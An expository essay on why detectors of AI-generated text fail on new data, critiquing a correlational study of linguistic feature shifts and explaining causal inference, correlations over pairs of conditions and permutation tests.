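# Correlation and causation in explaining why classifiers fail on new data: feature shifts and controlled interventions

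## Detectors, generalisation gaps and basic causal terms

A detector of AI-generated text is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, in this case human-written or AI-generated. Teachers want detectors for coursework, conference organisers want them for peer reviews, and online platforms want them for spam. Detectors often perform almost perfectly on texts that resemble their training examples and much worse on others. Researchers have tried to explain this drop by looking for properties of the writing that changed along with it, but whether such a property explains the drop depends on whether it caused the failures or merely accompanied them.

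### From text to verdict

A detector is a function f that takes a text x and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means that the text looks machine-made. Developers usually start from an existing language model. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took RoBERTa, a 2019 model that converts a passage into a list of numbers, and added one layer that converts those numbers into a score. They then fine-tuned the whole network by running texts of known authorship through it and adjusting its internal weights step by step to reduce a penalty. The penalty is −log f(x) for an AI text and −log(1 − f(x)) for a human text, so a human essay with a score of 0.99 incurs about five times the penalty of one with a score of 0.6. Because the penalty depends only on the score and the true label, any regularity that divides the training texts correctly will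 lower it, whether it is a lasting trait of machine prose or an accident of data collection.

The user of a detector picks a threshold and treats every text that scores at or above it as AI-generated. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that score at or above the threshold, and the detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of AI texts that do. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, treat the errors as functions of the threshold, since a higher threshold reduces false positives but lets more AI text through. They suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5 per cent, and then set the threshold to fit. Researchers also fix the false positive rate first when they report a detection rate "at a 1 per cent false positive rate".

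Accuracy, the share of all texts labelled correctly, combines the two rates in proportions that depend on how many texts of each kind the test contains, so it can be badly misleading. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (Morloher, Reschke and Mady, 2026) reports an experiment with a test set of 1,199 human news articles and 3,597 AI-generated ones. One RoBERTa detector caught nearly all the AI articles but also flagged 43.37 per cent of the human ones. Another, with different training data, flagged only one human article and caught 48 per cent of the AI ones. The second detector's accuracy was 61 per cent, while the first's works out at about 89 per cent. The first scores far higher, despite wrongly flagging more than four in ten human articles, because three quarters of the test set was AI text.

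### Detectors that use token probabilities

Fine-tuned classifiers need labelled examples. A different family of detectors does without them and exploits the way a language model writes, which is to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), choose one, and repeat. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the estimated probabilities after the word "President" are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald". A text that keeps to likely tokens is unsurprising to the model, and log-perplexity measures the surprise:

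log PPL = −(1/L) × the sum over all L tokens of log p(token | the tokens before it)

After the sign change, "Joe" would add 0.99 to that sum and "Donald" would add 2.21. The simplest detector of this kind, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe in *DetectGPT*, averages the log probabilities and compares the result with a threshold. Their own method also makes small random rewrites of the passage. Machine text tends to become less probable under such rewrites, while human text may become more or less probable.

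Raw perplexity can mislead a detector because the detector has no access to the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will have high perplexity and so look human-written. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by dividing a text's log-perplexity by a measure of how improbable one language model's predictions are, on average, under another model on the same text. The resulting detector, Binoculars, classifies text with a low ratio as machine-generated.

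Mitchell and colleagues hoped that detectors without a training set would avoid trained detectors' tendency to overfit to particular topics. But their performance still depends on which model generated the text. In *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, David (2026) tested Binoculars, a detector without a training set, on academic text at a 1 per cent false positive rate. It detected 62 per cent of the text from GPT-3.5 and 0 per cent from three later OpenAI models. Fine-tuned detectors with training examples from each of those models caught 99 per cent or more.

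David's results also show why one number is rarely enough to judge a detector. A common summary is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text ranks as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is chance. For Binoculars on academic text from GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.88 and the accuracy 81 per cent, but the detection rate was zero at a threshold that clears 99 per cent of human texts. This happens because enough human texts rank among the most machine-like that a threshold strict enough to clear them also clears the AI texts.

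### When the data change

Here, a condition is the combination of prompt, generating model and text domain (such as news or product reviews) used to produce the data. Distribution shift occurs when a detector is used on texts whose distribution differs from that of its training texts. The generalisation gap is the detector's accuracy on its training condition minus its accuracy on another condition.

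The generalisation gap can be very large. Shen and colleagues trained a detector on academic peer reviews, and at a 1 per cent false positive rate it caught 99.9 per cent of the AI reviews in held-out data. On MAGE, a benchmark with ten text domains and 27 generators, the same detector caught 3.4 per cent of the AI text. Its scores barely separated the two classes there (AUROC 0.533), so moving the threshold would not have fixed the problem.

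That comparison changes topic and generator at once. To isolate the effect of topic, Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's domains and tested them on the tenth, with the same pool of generators throughout. The average detection rate was 59 per cent, against 80 per cent for a detector trained on all ten domains. More worryingly, the detectors made many errors with high confidence, giving 3,019 of 5,000 human texts from unseen domains a score of at least 0.95. Changing the generator can do comparable damage. In David's experiments, a detector trained on GPT-3.5 text caught 97 per cent of new GPT-3.5 text but 22 per cent of text from o4-mini, a later model from the same company.

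Large gaps are common but not inevitable. The MAGE detector had an average detection rate of 90 per cent on HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT answers, which was higher than its rate on MAGE itself. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports detectors that still perform well on a generator left out of training when the training data includes fourteen others. In the 2025 tests by Jabarian and Imas, the commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages from four models of that period. Any explanation of the gaps therefore also has to account for the cases where detectors work well on new data.

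The explanation for a classifier's failure determines which verdicts to distrust and what to repair. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a classifier that infers diagnoses from medical records and loses accuracy at new hospitals because it gives weight to formatting markers. A hospital that sees many cases of the disease may also have its own boilerplate, which then predicts the disease as long as the records come from that hospital. The sensible repair is to remove the boilerplate, since more records from the same hospitals would not help.

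Proposed explanations of how AI-text detectors generalise imply different risks and remedies. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that the response that carries over to new generators is a response to how typical a text looks, which the language model already had before any fine-tuning. If so, people who write conventional prose risk being flagged as AI, and further fine-tuning will not protect them. *SnapJudge* conjectures that its LaTeX-based detector transfers less well because it relies partly on markup habits that differ between models. In that case the remedy would be to remove the markup, and writing conventionally would not put people at risk.

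A plausible explanation for a detector's errors can be hard to confirm. The RoBERTa detector that flagged 43 per cent of human journalism was trained on question-and-answer data. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained on the same data, flagged only one human article but missed more than half of the AI ones. Morloher and colleagues attribute these misses to the question-and-answer material, which they think taught the model to recognise a helpful assistant rather than machine text in general. Yet RoBERTa was trained on the same material and missed almost nothing. Training on broader data then fixed RoBERTa's false positives but halved its detections. The new data may have taught it something better, or may mainly have lowered its scores. The two error rates alone are not enough to tell which.

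### Causal terms, with passive voice as the example

Scientific abstracts often use the passive voice, as in "the samples were heated", and news articles use it less. Suppose that AI-written abstracts also use it less than human-written ones. A detector trained on abstracts might then learn to give high scores to texts with few passives, and so flag articles by human journalists. This explanation is consistent with the results of a correlational study. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) reports that detectors with near-perfect accuracy on abstracts fell to as little as 57 per cent on news. Discussing whether reliance on passives caused that drop requires some causal terms.

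An association is a statistical relation between two quantities, whatever produces it. If texts with passives receive lower scores on average than texts without them, voice and score are associated, even if the detector does not respond to voice at all. For example, a detector might give every lab report 0.2 and every restaurant review 0.6 because of their vocabulary. If there are equal numbers of each, and four fifths of the lab reports but only one fifth of the reviews contain passives, the texts with passives average 0.28 and the others 0.52, a difference of 0.24 that the passives did not cause.

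Genre is the confounder in this example because it influences both the supposed cause (the voice) and the outcome (the score), which makes them vary together. Comparing lab reports only with lab reports, and reviews only with reviews, would remove the difference in scores. This works when the analyst knows and has measured the confounders, and when each genre contains both active and passive texts. If every lab report used the passive, there would be no active lab reports to compare them with.

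An intervention removes the need to list confounders. The researcher sets the voice of a text, for example by changing "the samples were heated" to "we heated the samples", and runs the detector again, instead of collecting texts that happen to differ in voice. Genre cannot explain a difference in score, because the genre has not changed.

The rewrite adds the word "we" because an active sentence has to say who did the heating, which a passive one can leave out. If the detector responds to first-person pronouns, part of the effect of changing the voice comes from the added pronoun. The pronoun is then a mediator, meaning a variable on the path from cause to outcome. It needs different treatment from a confounder such as genre, because holding it constant removes part of the effect itself rather than a distortion. Doing so makes sense only if the question is about the verb form apart from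 the other changes that grammar requires.

A counterfactual concerns a particular case under circumstances that did not occur: what score would this very abstract have received, had its author avoided the passive? Write S(1) for a text's score with the feature and S(0) for the score of the same text without it. The average treatment effect is

E[S(1) − S(0)]

where E stands for the average over a population of texts. In the example of the lab reports and reviews it is zero, since no text's score depends on voice, even though the association is −0.24. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) applies the same formula to image classifiers, writing "do" for the act of setting a concept to present or absent, to distinguish it from merely observing the concept.

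An average effect should be reported with the population it covers, because it can hide differences between subgroups. Feder and colleagues define a conditional version that averages over a subgroup, such as human texts only. For detectors, splitting by authorship is close to essential, because a feature that raises every score by 0.1 makes errors more likely on human texts and less likely on AI texts. Showing that a feature affects the score therefore does not show that it affects accuracy, and why accuracy fell between two conditions is a separate causal question.

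For an untouched text, only one of S(1) and S(0) is available, because the abstract either contains passives or does not, and the detector scores the version that exists. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It is severe in medicine, since a patient who took a drug cannot also have gone without it. It is less severe for detectors, because a researcher can run the same unchanged detector on a second version of the text, though somebody has to write that version first.

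The version without the passive can also be written in more than one way. "We heated the samples", "Li heated the samples" and "the samples reached 80 degrees" all avoid the passive, and a detector may score each differently. Feder and colleagues discuss the same difficulty using an online forum where users choose an icon for their posts. If red and blue versions of an icon have different effects and nobody recorded the colour, "the effect of the icon" has no single value, even if the icon is assigned at random. Similarly, S(0) has no definite value for a passive sentence until the researcher specifies what replaces the passive.

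## The study that correlated feature shifts with detector accuracy

Xia and colleagues compared whole conditions, which is less laborious than writing a second version of every text. They measured how the language differed between conditions and checked whether detectors did worse where it differed more. This procedure is also used outside the detection of AI-generated text. *Domain Divergences* (2020), a survey, correlated measures of the distance between datasets with the performance that language-processing systems lost in moving from one dataset to another. However, an overall distance does not show which features of the writing differ. Xia and colleagues used 80 separate features, such as the frequency of past-tense verbs or the number of short sentences, so a high correlation would at least involve a specific feature.

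### 168 conditions and three tests

The 12,000 human texts came equally from four domains: abstracts of scientific papers, Amazon product reviews, news articles, and answers to factual questions. For each human text, seven language models each wrote a counterpart on the same topic under each of six prompting strategies, producing 504,000 AI texts. The models, all from 2024 or early 2025, were Llama 70B, Mistral 123B, DeepSeek 70B, Solar 22B and three sizes of Qwen.

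The simplest strategy, the 0-shot prompt, gave the model little more than a title or question and a target length. The 3-shot prompt added three human-written examples, and the style prompt added one, with an instruction to imitate its style but not its content. Two "chain-of-thought" (CoT) prompts were meant to make the model work step by step. The 0-shot version only added the phrase "let's think step by step", while the 1-shot version showed the model, step by step, how one human text was written. In the last strategy, self-refine, the model criticised and revised its own draft until it judged the result more human-sounding than the human original, or had tried three times.

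Xia and colleagues then cleaned the AI texts, deleting section titles, bullet points, asterisks and openers such as "Certainly!". Without this step, the detectors might have learned little beyond formatting.

Six prompts, seven models and four domains make 168 conditions. For each condition the researchers fine-tuned one detector from XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa) and another from DeBERTa, a similar language model, for 336 detectors in all. They tested these in three ways, each of which varies one component of the condition and holds the other two fixed:

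- The cross-prompt test runs a detector on texts from all six prompts, with the same model and domain. Over all models and domains this gives 1,008 pairs of training and test conditions for each architecture.
- The cross-model test runs it on texts from all seven models, with the same domain and always the 0-shot prompt (196 pairs).
- The cross-dataset test runs it on all four domains, with the same model and again the 0-shot prompt (112 pairs).

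The researchers chose the prompts and kept the model and topics constant, so if a detector does worse on one prompt's texts than on another's, the prompt caused the difference. But it is still unclear which of the many differences between the resulting texts was responsible.

### From feature gaps to a correlation

For each feature and each pair of conditions, Xia and colleagues computed a feature shift:

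shift = (human average − AI average in the training condition) − (human average − AI average in the test condition)

One example in the paper, a review of a television antenna, shows how the shift is calculated. The human review contains five short sentences (ten words or fewer). Llama's version contains none under the 1-shot CoT prompt and two under the 0-shot prompt. The feature gap is therefore 5 for the 1-shot CoT prompt and 3 for the 0-shot prompt, so a detector trained on the first and tested on the second has a shift of 2.

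The human review appears on both sides of that subtraction and cancels out. The human averages also roughly cancel in every cross-prompt and cross-model test, because the human texts in both conditions come from the same source, so the shift reflects only a change in the AI texts. In the cross-dataset test, the human texts change too, so a shift between abstracts and news combines the difference between scientists' and journalists' writing with the difference between a model's imitations of each.

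Next, the researchers listed the accuracies for all the pairs in a test alongside the shifts in one feature f, and computed

Corr(f) = |r(accuracy, shift in f)|

where r is the Pearson correlation. It equals 1 or −1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when they show no linear trend. Its square is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line fitted to that feature would account for. Xia and colleagues repeated this for all 80 features and graded the results: from 0.1 a correlation counts as low, from 0.3 as moderate, from 0.5 as high and from 0.7 as strong. The vertical bars discard the sign, so a coefficient does not reveal whether accuracy fell as the gap widened or as it narrowed.

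The formula uses accuracy itself, not the drop in accuracy from the training condition. This would make little difference if every detector were near-perfect on new texts from its own training condition. Most were, with accuracies of 98 per cent or more, but the DeBERTa detector for Llama's 3-shot news articles reached only 79 per cent, and the RoBERTa detector for Llama's 0-shot answers reached 85 per cent.

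### Where accuracy fell, and what moved with it

Average accuracy fell to between 80 and 89 per cent when detectors transferred to or from 3-shot texts, while switching between the other prompts made little difference. Some of this drop may not be due to transfer, because a few of the 3-shot conditions were hard even for detectors trained on them. Among changes of model, accuracy suffered most when detectors trained on Qwen or Solar text were tested on Llama text. Changing the domain led to the largest losses overall. Detectors trained on abstracts scored 57 per cent on news, the lowest result and close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news.

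The correlations follow a different order. Table cells with two entries give DeBERTa first and RoBERTa second. The last column counts the features whose correlation remained significant after the stricter of two corrections for multiple testing.

| Test | Most correlated feature overall | Features left after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-prompt | passive voice 0.109; present tense 0.116 | 2; 3 |
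| Cross-model | past tense 0.416; "it" 0.385 | 15; 28 |
| Cross-dataset | passive voice 0.296; passive voice 0.287 | 0; 0 |

The cross-model results are the most solid, but even there a coefficient of 0.416 corresponds to only about 17 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The top-ranked feature also differs between the two architectures, and the coefficient for "it" is 0.385 with RoBERTa but 0.236 with DeBERTa. Across prompts, the best single feature accounts for little more than 1 per cent of the variation.

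Some individual combinations of model and domain have much higher correlations. For Llama's product reviews, the cross-prompt correlation between accuracy and the number of short sentences exceeds 0.7. Accuracy dropped sharply when detectors trained on 1-shot CoT reviews were tested on reviews from other prompts, and the short-sentence counts changed along with it. Seven of the 56 combinations of architecture, model and domain have a coefficient of 0.7 or more for their most correlated feature. At the other extreme, that coefficient is 0.07 for Qwen 72B's abstracts with DeBERTa. Xia and colleagues conclude that no single linguistic signal explains all the cases, which seems right. The highest coefficients also need some caution, because each is the best of many features over only 36 pairs.

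The corrections in the last column account for the number of features tested. A researcher who tests 80 features unrelated to accuracy at the usual 5 per cent level can expect about four to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the stricter of the two, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0006 for 80 features. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass. Under this procedure, 37 features passed for DeBERTa and 58 for RoBERTa in the cross-model test, and again none passed in the cross-dataset test.

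For example, the correlation for passive voice, 0.296 across 112 pairs, has a p-value of roughly 0.0015 by the textbook formula, which treats the pairs as independent. That would be clearly significant for a feature chosen in advance, but not for the best of 80 features. Spearman correlations, which compare ranks and so also pick up curved relationships, made no feature significant in the cross-dataset test either.

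### Passive voice as an explanation

So no single feature shift in the study correlates reliably with the largest accuracy losses it found. Xia and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their robustness checks, attributing the cross-dataset losses to broad changes in the data rather than to one dominant cue. A page earlier, however, they attribute the same losses to passive voice, writing that abstracts contain more passive constructions, which "likely makes them a poor source domain" for training detectors. They also call the correlation moderate, although 0.296 and 0.287 are both low on their own scale.

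Another weakness of the explanation is that it relies on how common passives are in abstracts, while the correlation is based on shifts in the gap between human and AI texts. If passives made up 30 per cent of the verbs in both human and AI abstracts, the gap would be zero and a detector could not use passives to tell them apart. The rate matters only if the AI models failed to match it, or if the detector learned some other habit from passive-heavy prose and carried it over to news.

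Xia and colleagues repeatedly use causal language in their discussion. The title presents the paper as an explanation of generalisation, and they write that "clear linguistic drivers" emerge for particular pairs of model and dataset. They also report that different detectors rely on different features. This is a causal claim, because it implies that a detector's score would change if the feature did, but their evidence is a difference between correlation coefficients. They are more careful in the abstract, where they describe generalisation as "significantly associated" with tense and pronouns.

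Xia and colleagues address causation most clearly in the fourth of the paper's five limitations. They write that the analysis "does not establish causal relationships between feature shifts and performance drops" and that verifying causality would take "controlled interventions or counterfactual examples". They are right, and the limitation applies to every explanation in the results. The sentence about passives in abstracts is best read as a conjecture that the study gives reason to test.

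### What correlational studies do well

The study is still useful. It took about 400 GPU hours and covered conditions that would take a lot of resources to explore by editing texts one feature at a time. Once the detectors' accuracies have been measured, researchers can add another feature to the existing 80 by measuring it in the same texts, without training new detectors.

Correlations can also be far stronger than these. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts, then trained a detector on each version's output and tested it on all the others. They measured the distance between two versions' vocabularies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when every word has the same frequency in both and 1 when they share no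 words. Across 253 pairs of versions, the rank correlation between this distance and the detection rate was −0.85.

The researchers also checked their result more carefully than most. Because 253 pairs built from 23 versions are not independent, they shuffled the version labels 10,000 times to test whether chance could explain the correlation, and no shuffle matched the real figure. After they adjusted for release date, vendor and text length, the correlation was still −0.80. Detectors trained on a vendor's earlier versions missed most rewrites from only two versions, GPT-5 (26.6 per cent caught) and Meta's Muse-Glimmer (3.8 per cent caught), and these were the two whose vocabulary was farthest from that of their nearest predecessor.

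Nakajima and Mizuno call vocabulary "one candidate explanation" and write that it correlates with detection. This explanation is close to certain for one of their detectors, because its only input is which words occur in a passage (its correlation was −0.83). Their main detectors, fine-tuned from RoBERTa, take whole passages as input, so a change in vocabulary could accompany some other change that causes them to fail.

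A correlation can be used to predict a classifier's accuracy without knowing the cause, as long as it holds in the new conditions. The prediction is most useful when testing the classifier directly would be expensive. Anyone with access to a new language model can have it write a few hundred texts and run the detector on them, which is more informative than predicting the result from word frequencies. Testing is more expensive when people have to label the examples, as they do for the classifiers in *DoDo Learning* (2023), which detect abuse aimed at public figures. The paper reports a correlation of 0.7 between the similarity of two datasets' vocabularies and a classifier's performance on the unseen one, and suggests checking similarity before paying for labels. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) fitted a regression to differences in six properties of the data, which reduced the error in predicting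 a model's performance on a new dataset.

*When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents StyloCheck, a comparable tool for AI-text detection. It is meant to predict when a detector will fail on text that imitates a particular author. Across seven detectors, its predictions correlated with the actual changes in performance at about 0.85. But StyloCheck makes its predictions by running each detector on deliberately altered texts, so it goes beyond passive measurement.

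Surveys of many features also help narrow down what to test. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) examined classifiers built from 284 linguistic features across 30 language models and ten domains. Most of the indicators depended on the context. Only removing lexical richness, roughly the variety of words in a text, consistently hurt performance on unseen model families. This is compatible with the absence of a universal signal in the study by Xia and colleagues, because a feature that separates human from AI text by the same margin everywhere has a feature shift near zero and so has little chance to correlate with failures.

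Of the hypotheses that Xia and colleagues supply, the one about short sentences in Llama's reviews is probably the most promising. A detector trained on 1-shot CoT reviews, which contain few short sentences, might learn to treat them as a sign of a human author and then classify AI reviews that contain some as human. But the 1-shot CoT prompt also asked for a title, and the antenna review it produced opens with one in quotation marks, which neither the human review nor the 0-shot version has. A detector that had only learned to look for the title could be near-perfect on 1-shot CoT reviews and fail on the other prompts in much the same way.

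## What a correlation over pairs of conditions can register

Xia and colleagues take the absolute value of the correlation but keep the sign of each shift, so swapping the training and test conditions changes the shift in the antenna example from 2 to −2. The derivation below follows the printed formula, in which these opposite shifts can cancel. If the released code took the absolute value of each shift, the cancellation would not affect the published coefficients, but the problems of dependence and selection would remain.

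### Equal losses cancel

Let g_i be the feature gap in condition i, and A_ij the accuracy of a detector trained on condition i and tested on condition j. With m conditions there are m² pairs, including those where i and j are the same. The shifts g_i − g_j average to zero over all of them, because every shift occurs once with each sign. The covariance of accuracy and shift, which is the numerator of the Pearson correlation, is therefore the average of their product:

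cov = (1/m²) × the sum over all i and j of A_ij (g_i − g_j)

This sum splits into two parts. In one, each g_i multiplies the total accuracy of the detector trained on i, which is m times its mean accuracy R_i. In the other, each g_j multiplies the total accuracy of all detectors on test condition j, which is m times their mean C_j. So

cov = (1/m) × the sum over all i of g_i (R_i − C_i)

The accuracies enter only through R_i − C_i, which is how much better condition i is for training than for testing. If detectors lose as much accuracy going from i to j as from j to i, all these differences are zero, and so is the correlation for every feature.

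A correlation over pairs of conditions can be badly misleading, as two hypothetical cases show. Both have three conditions, with feature gaps of 0, 1 and 2. In the first case, accuracy is 1 − 0.1 × |shift|, so the feature fully determines accuracy. In the second, the detector trained on the third condition scores 0.6 on the other two, for whatever reason, and every other accuracy is 1.

| Shift | Accuracy if losses are symmetric | Accuracy if only the third detector fails |
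|---|---|---|
| −2 (one pair) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| −1 (two pairs) | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| 0 (three pairs) | 1.0 each | 1.0 each |
| 1 (two pairs) | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.0 and 0.6 |
| 2 (one pair) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If accuracy falls by the same amount for positive and negative shifts of equal size, its correlation with the signed shift is 0. The correlation would be −1 if absolute shifts were used instead.

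When only the third detector fails, R_i − C_i is 0.133 for each of the first two conditions and −0.267 for the third, and the covariance is −0.133. Dividing by the standard deviations of the shifts (1.155) and the accuracies (0.166) gives a correlation of −0.69, which is high on Xia and colleagues' scale. The example assumes only the feature's three gaps, so any other feature with evenly spaced gaps in the same order also gets −0.69, whatever its units. With uneven spacing, the correlation falls between −0.40, when the second condition resembles the third, and −0.80, when it resembles the first. If the three conditions went from casual to formal prose, then passives, long words and long sentences might all increase in that order, and all would correlate similarly with the failure.

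In the study, detectors did worse when transferred either to or from the 3-shot prompt, and any part of that loss that was equal in both directions had no effect on the coefficients. The weak cross-prompt correlations, 0.116 at most, are therefore poor evidence that language mattered little there. The most prominent cross-model loss, from Qwen or Solar to Llama, occurred in only one direction, and the cross-model test produced the highest overall coefficients. That may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect from the formula.

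A signed shift also cannot distinguish poor training data from difficult test data. Xia and colleagues offer explanations of both kinds. For Llama's reviews, they point to detectors trained on 1-shot CoT texts, while elsewhere they report that detectors transfer less well to AI texts containing "we". The formula combines the two effects in R_i − C_i, so the coefficient is the same whichever produced the difference.

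### The highest coefficient a feature can reach

The standard deviation of the shifts is always √2 times that of the gaps, so the correlation simplifies to

r = corr(g, R − C) × K, where K = sd(R − C) / (√2 × sd(A))

Here corr(g, R − C) is an ordinary correlation over the m conditions (six for prompts). K depends only on the accuracies, so it is the same for every feature, and no feature's coefficient can exceed it. A researcher can therefore calculate the highest possible coefficient before measuring any features.

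For Llama's reviews, a reasonable simplification is that the detector trained on 1-shot CoT texts loses the same amount on each of the other five prompts and that the remaining detectors lose nothing. K is then 0.76. Xia and colleagues report coefficients close to this limit for this combination, 0.736 with DeBERTa and 0.758 with RoBERTa. Any feature that sets the 1-shot CoT reviews apart from five otherwise similar sets would correlate about as strongly, so these coefficients don't specifically support the short-sentence hypothesis. For example, if only the 1-shot CoT reviews had titles, the correlation for the presence of a title would be exactly 0.76.

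Pooling the 28 combinations of model and domain lowers the coefficients further. The pooled covariance is the average of the 28 separate covariances, so if a feature correlates positively with failure for one model and negatively for another, the two partly cancel. Differences in overall accuracy between combinations also increase the standard deviation in the denominator without changing the covariance in the numerator. So a pooled coefficient near 0.1 is compatible with much stronger relationships within particular combinations.

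Accuracy also has a ceiling of 100 per cent. Most pairs lie close to it, so a few bad transfers largely determine the correlation. Suppose, in the three-condition example, that accuracy falls by 0.1 for each unit of positive shift and stays at 1 for negative shifts. The shift again fully determines accuracy, but the correlation is −0.84, because a straight line would require accuracy to rise above 1, which is impossible. The ceiling also hides partial damage. If a detector's scores for AI texts drop from 0.99 to 0.6, it loses most of its margin, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 does not change. Average scores for each class would show the loss.

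The study's matrices include diagonal pairs, in which the training and test conditions are the same. These pairs make up a sixth of the cross-prompt comparisons and a quarter of the cross-dataset ones. Their shift is zero, apart from small differences between the training and test texts, and their accuracies cancel out of R_i − C_i. They still affect the standard deviations, so removing them changes the correlation in the one-sided example from −0.69 to −0.75.

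Using absolute shifts is the obvious way to fix the cancellation, but it makes the diagonal a much bigger problem. Suppose every detector scores 1.0 on its own condition and 0.8 on every other. All transfers then go equally well, so there are no differences between them for a feature to explain. Yet for gaps of 0, 1 and 2, accuracy correlates with the absolute shift at −0.85, because the diagonal combines zero shift with perfect accuracy. An analyst who switches to absolute shifts should therefore leave the diagonal out, as is standard when ecologists correlate two matrices of relations between animals. The guide *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* defines the coefficient over non-diagonal elements.

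### Why 36 pairs are not 36 observations

Six prompts give 36 pairs, but only six detectors and six test sets. If fine-tuning produces one poor detector, all the accuracies in its row will be lower. Political scientists have the same difficulty with data on pairs of countries. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give the example of a new leader who changes one country's relations with all the others at once. An analysis that treats those changes as independent counts one event many times. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) therefore assumes independence only between pairs that have no member in common. Six prompts can be split into at most three such pairs, and four domains into two.

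Xia and colleagues appear to have treated all the pairs as independent, since their counts of significant features match thresholds calculated that way. With 1,008 independent pairs and a Bonferroni correction for 80 features, a correlation has to exceed about 0.107 to be significant. The five significant cross-prompt correlations range from 0.108 to 0.116. If the pairs carried only as much information as 504 independent ones, the threshold would be 0.15 and none of the five would be significant.

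The error can be far larger than that. In *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, Dekker and Krause (2026) simulated networks of 20 to 100 actors in which the covariate under test had no effect on the outcome. Tests that relied on the normal distribution rejected this true null hypothesis in up to 96 per cent of cases. The outcomes were counts, such as messages between people, and a detector's errors on a test set are counts too. But the pairs in the detector study may depend on one another more or less strongly than those in the simulations, so the 96 per cent figure is not an estimate of the error rate in that study.

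Choosing the best of many features adds to the problem. With 36 independent points, a single unrelated feature rarely correlates with accuracy above 0.33. The largest correlation among 80 unrelated features typically reaches about 0.43, which would count as a moderate correlation.

The problem is worse with six conditions, because six numbers are easy to match by accident. The best of 80 unrelated features typically has a correlation of about 0.92 with R − C. Multiplying this by the limit of 0.76 for one failing prompt gives 0.70, so a "strong" coefficient is roughly what chance would produce. These figures assume independent features with normally distributed gaps. Many of the actual features overlap (the study counts both proper names and personal names, for instance), which reduces the effective number of features, but even 20 independent features would typically produce a best coefficient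 of 0.64.

The best coefficient for a combination therefore mostly reflects its K, since some feature will nearly always correlate strongly with six differences. Under the printed formula, the 0.07 for Qwen 72B's abstracts would then suggest that the losses there were almost equal in both directions, not that language was irrelevant.

### Relabelling the conditions

An analyst can use a permutation test instead of assuming that the pairs are independent. *Asymptotic theory of the quadratic assignment procedure for dyadic data analysis* (Shi and Ding, 2024) describes the usual version, called the Mantel test or quadratic assignment procedure (QAP). The analyst calculates the correlation between two matrices, then reorders the rows and columns of one matrix in the same way and recalculates the correlation, repeating this for all possible orders or a large random sample of them. The p-value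 is the share of reorderings that give a correlation at least as large in absolute value as the original.

In the detector study, this means shuffling the prompt labels on the feature gaps while leaving the accuracies unchanged. A detector that fails everywhere still does so after the shuffle, so the comparison preserves the dependence between that detector's results. Nakajima and Mizuno shuffled the labels of their language-model versions in this way.

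The results can differ enormously from those of the textbook formula. That formula assumes the 36 pairs are independent and gives a correlation of 0.76 a p-value below one in a million. In the simplified version of Llama's reviews, however, the coefficient depends only on which of the six gaps the shuffle assigns to the failing prompt. One shuffle in six assigns that prompt its original gap, so no feature can have a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17.

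The number of conditions limits how small the p-value can be. Six prompts have 720 possible orders, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.0014, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0006. Seven models have 5,040 orders, which is enough to get below the threshold. Four domains have only 24, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.042. With the same relabelling of the domains applied to all seven models, the cross-dataset test could not have confirmed passive voice, or any other feature, after a Bonferroni correction for 80 features. Its lack of significant features therefore does not show whether any of them matters.

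Relabelling can also correct for having selected the best feature. The analyst records the largest correlation among all 80 features for each shuffle, then compares the original maximum with these recorded values. Every feature receives the same shuffle, so overlapping features still overlap and the test does not over-correct for them.

Pooled data can be shuffled separately within each group or in the same way across all groups. Dekker and Krause relabel each network separately, but no actor in their simulations belongs to more than one network, whereas the 28 combinations in the cross-prompt test all share the same six prompts. Shuffling separately within each combination would allow a very large number of relabellings and produce very small p-values, but it would assume that whatever is peculiar about the 3-shot prompt for one model is unrelated to what is peculiar about it for another.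 Applying the same shuffle to all 28 combinations seems safer.

Permutation has its own weakness because it treats the conditions as interchangeable. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map, so that neighbouring sites had similar values. Shuffling the sites destroyed that similarity along with any link between the variables. As a result, a Mantel test meant to give 5 per cent false positives gave between 25 and 40 per cent with 50 sites and strong spatial structure, and up to 55 per cent with 200. Some of the seven language models are also related. Three are sizes of Qwen, and the DeepSeek model is a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's outputs. If related models resemble each other both in their writing and in how detectors handle them, the cross-model correlations could pass a permutation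 test for that reason alone.

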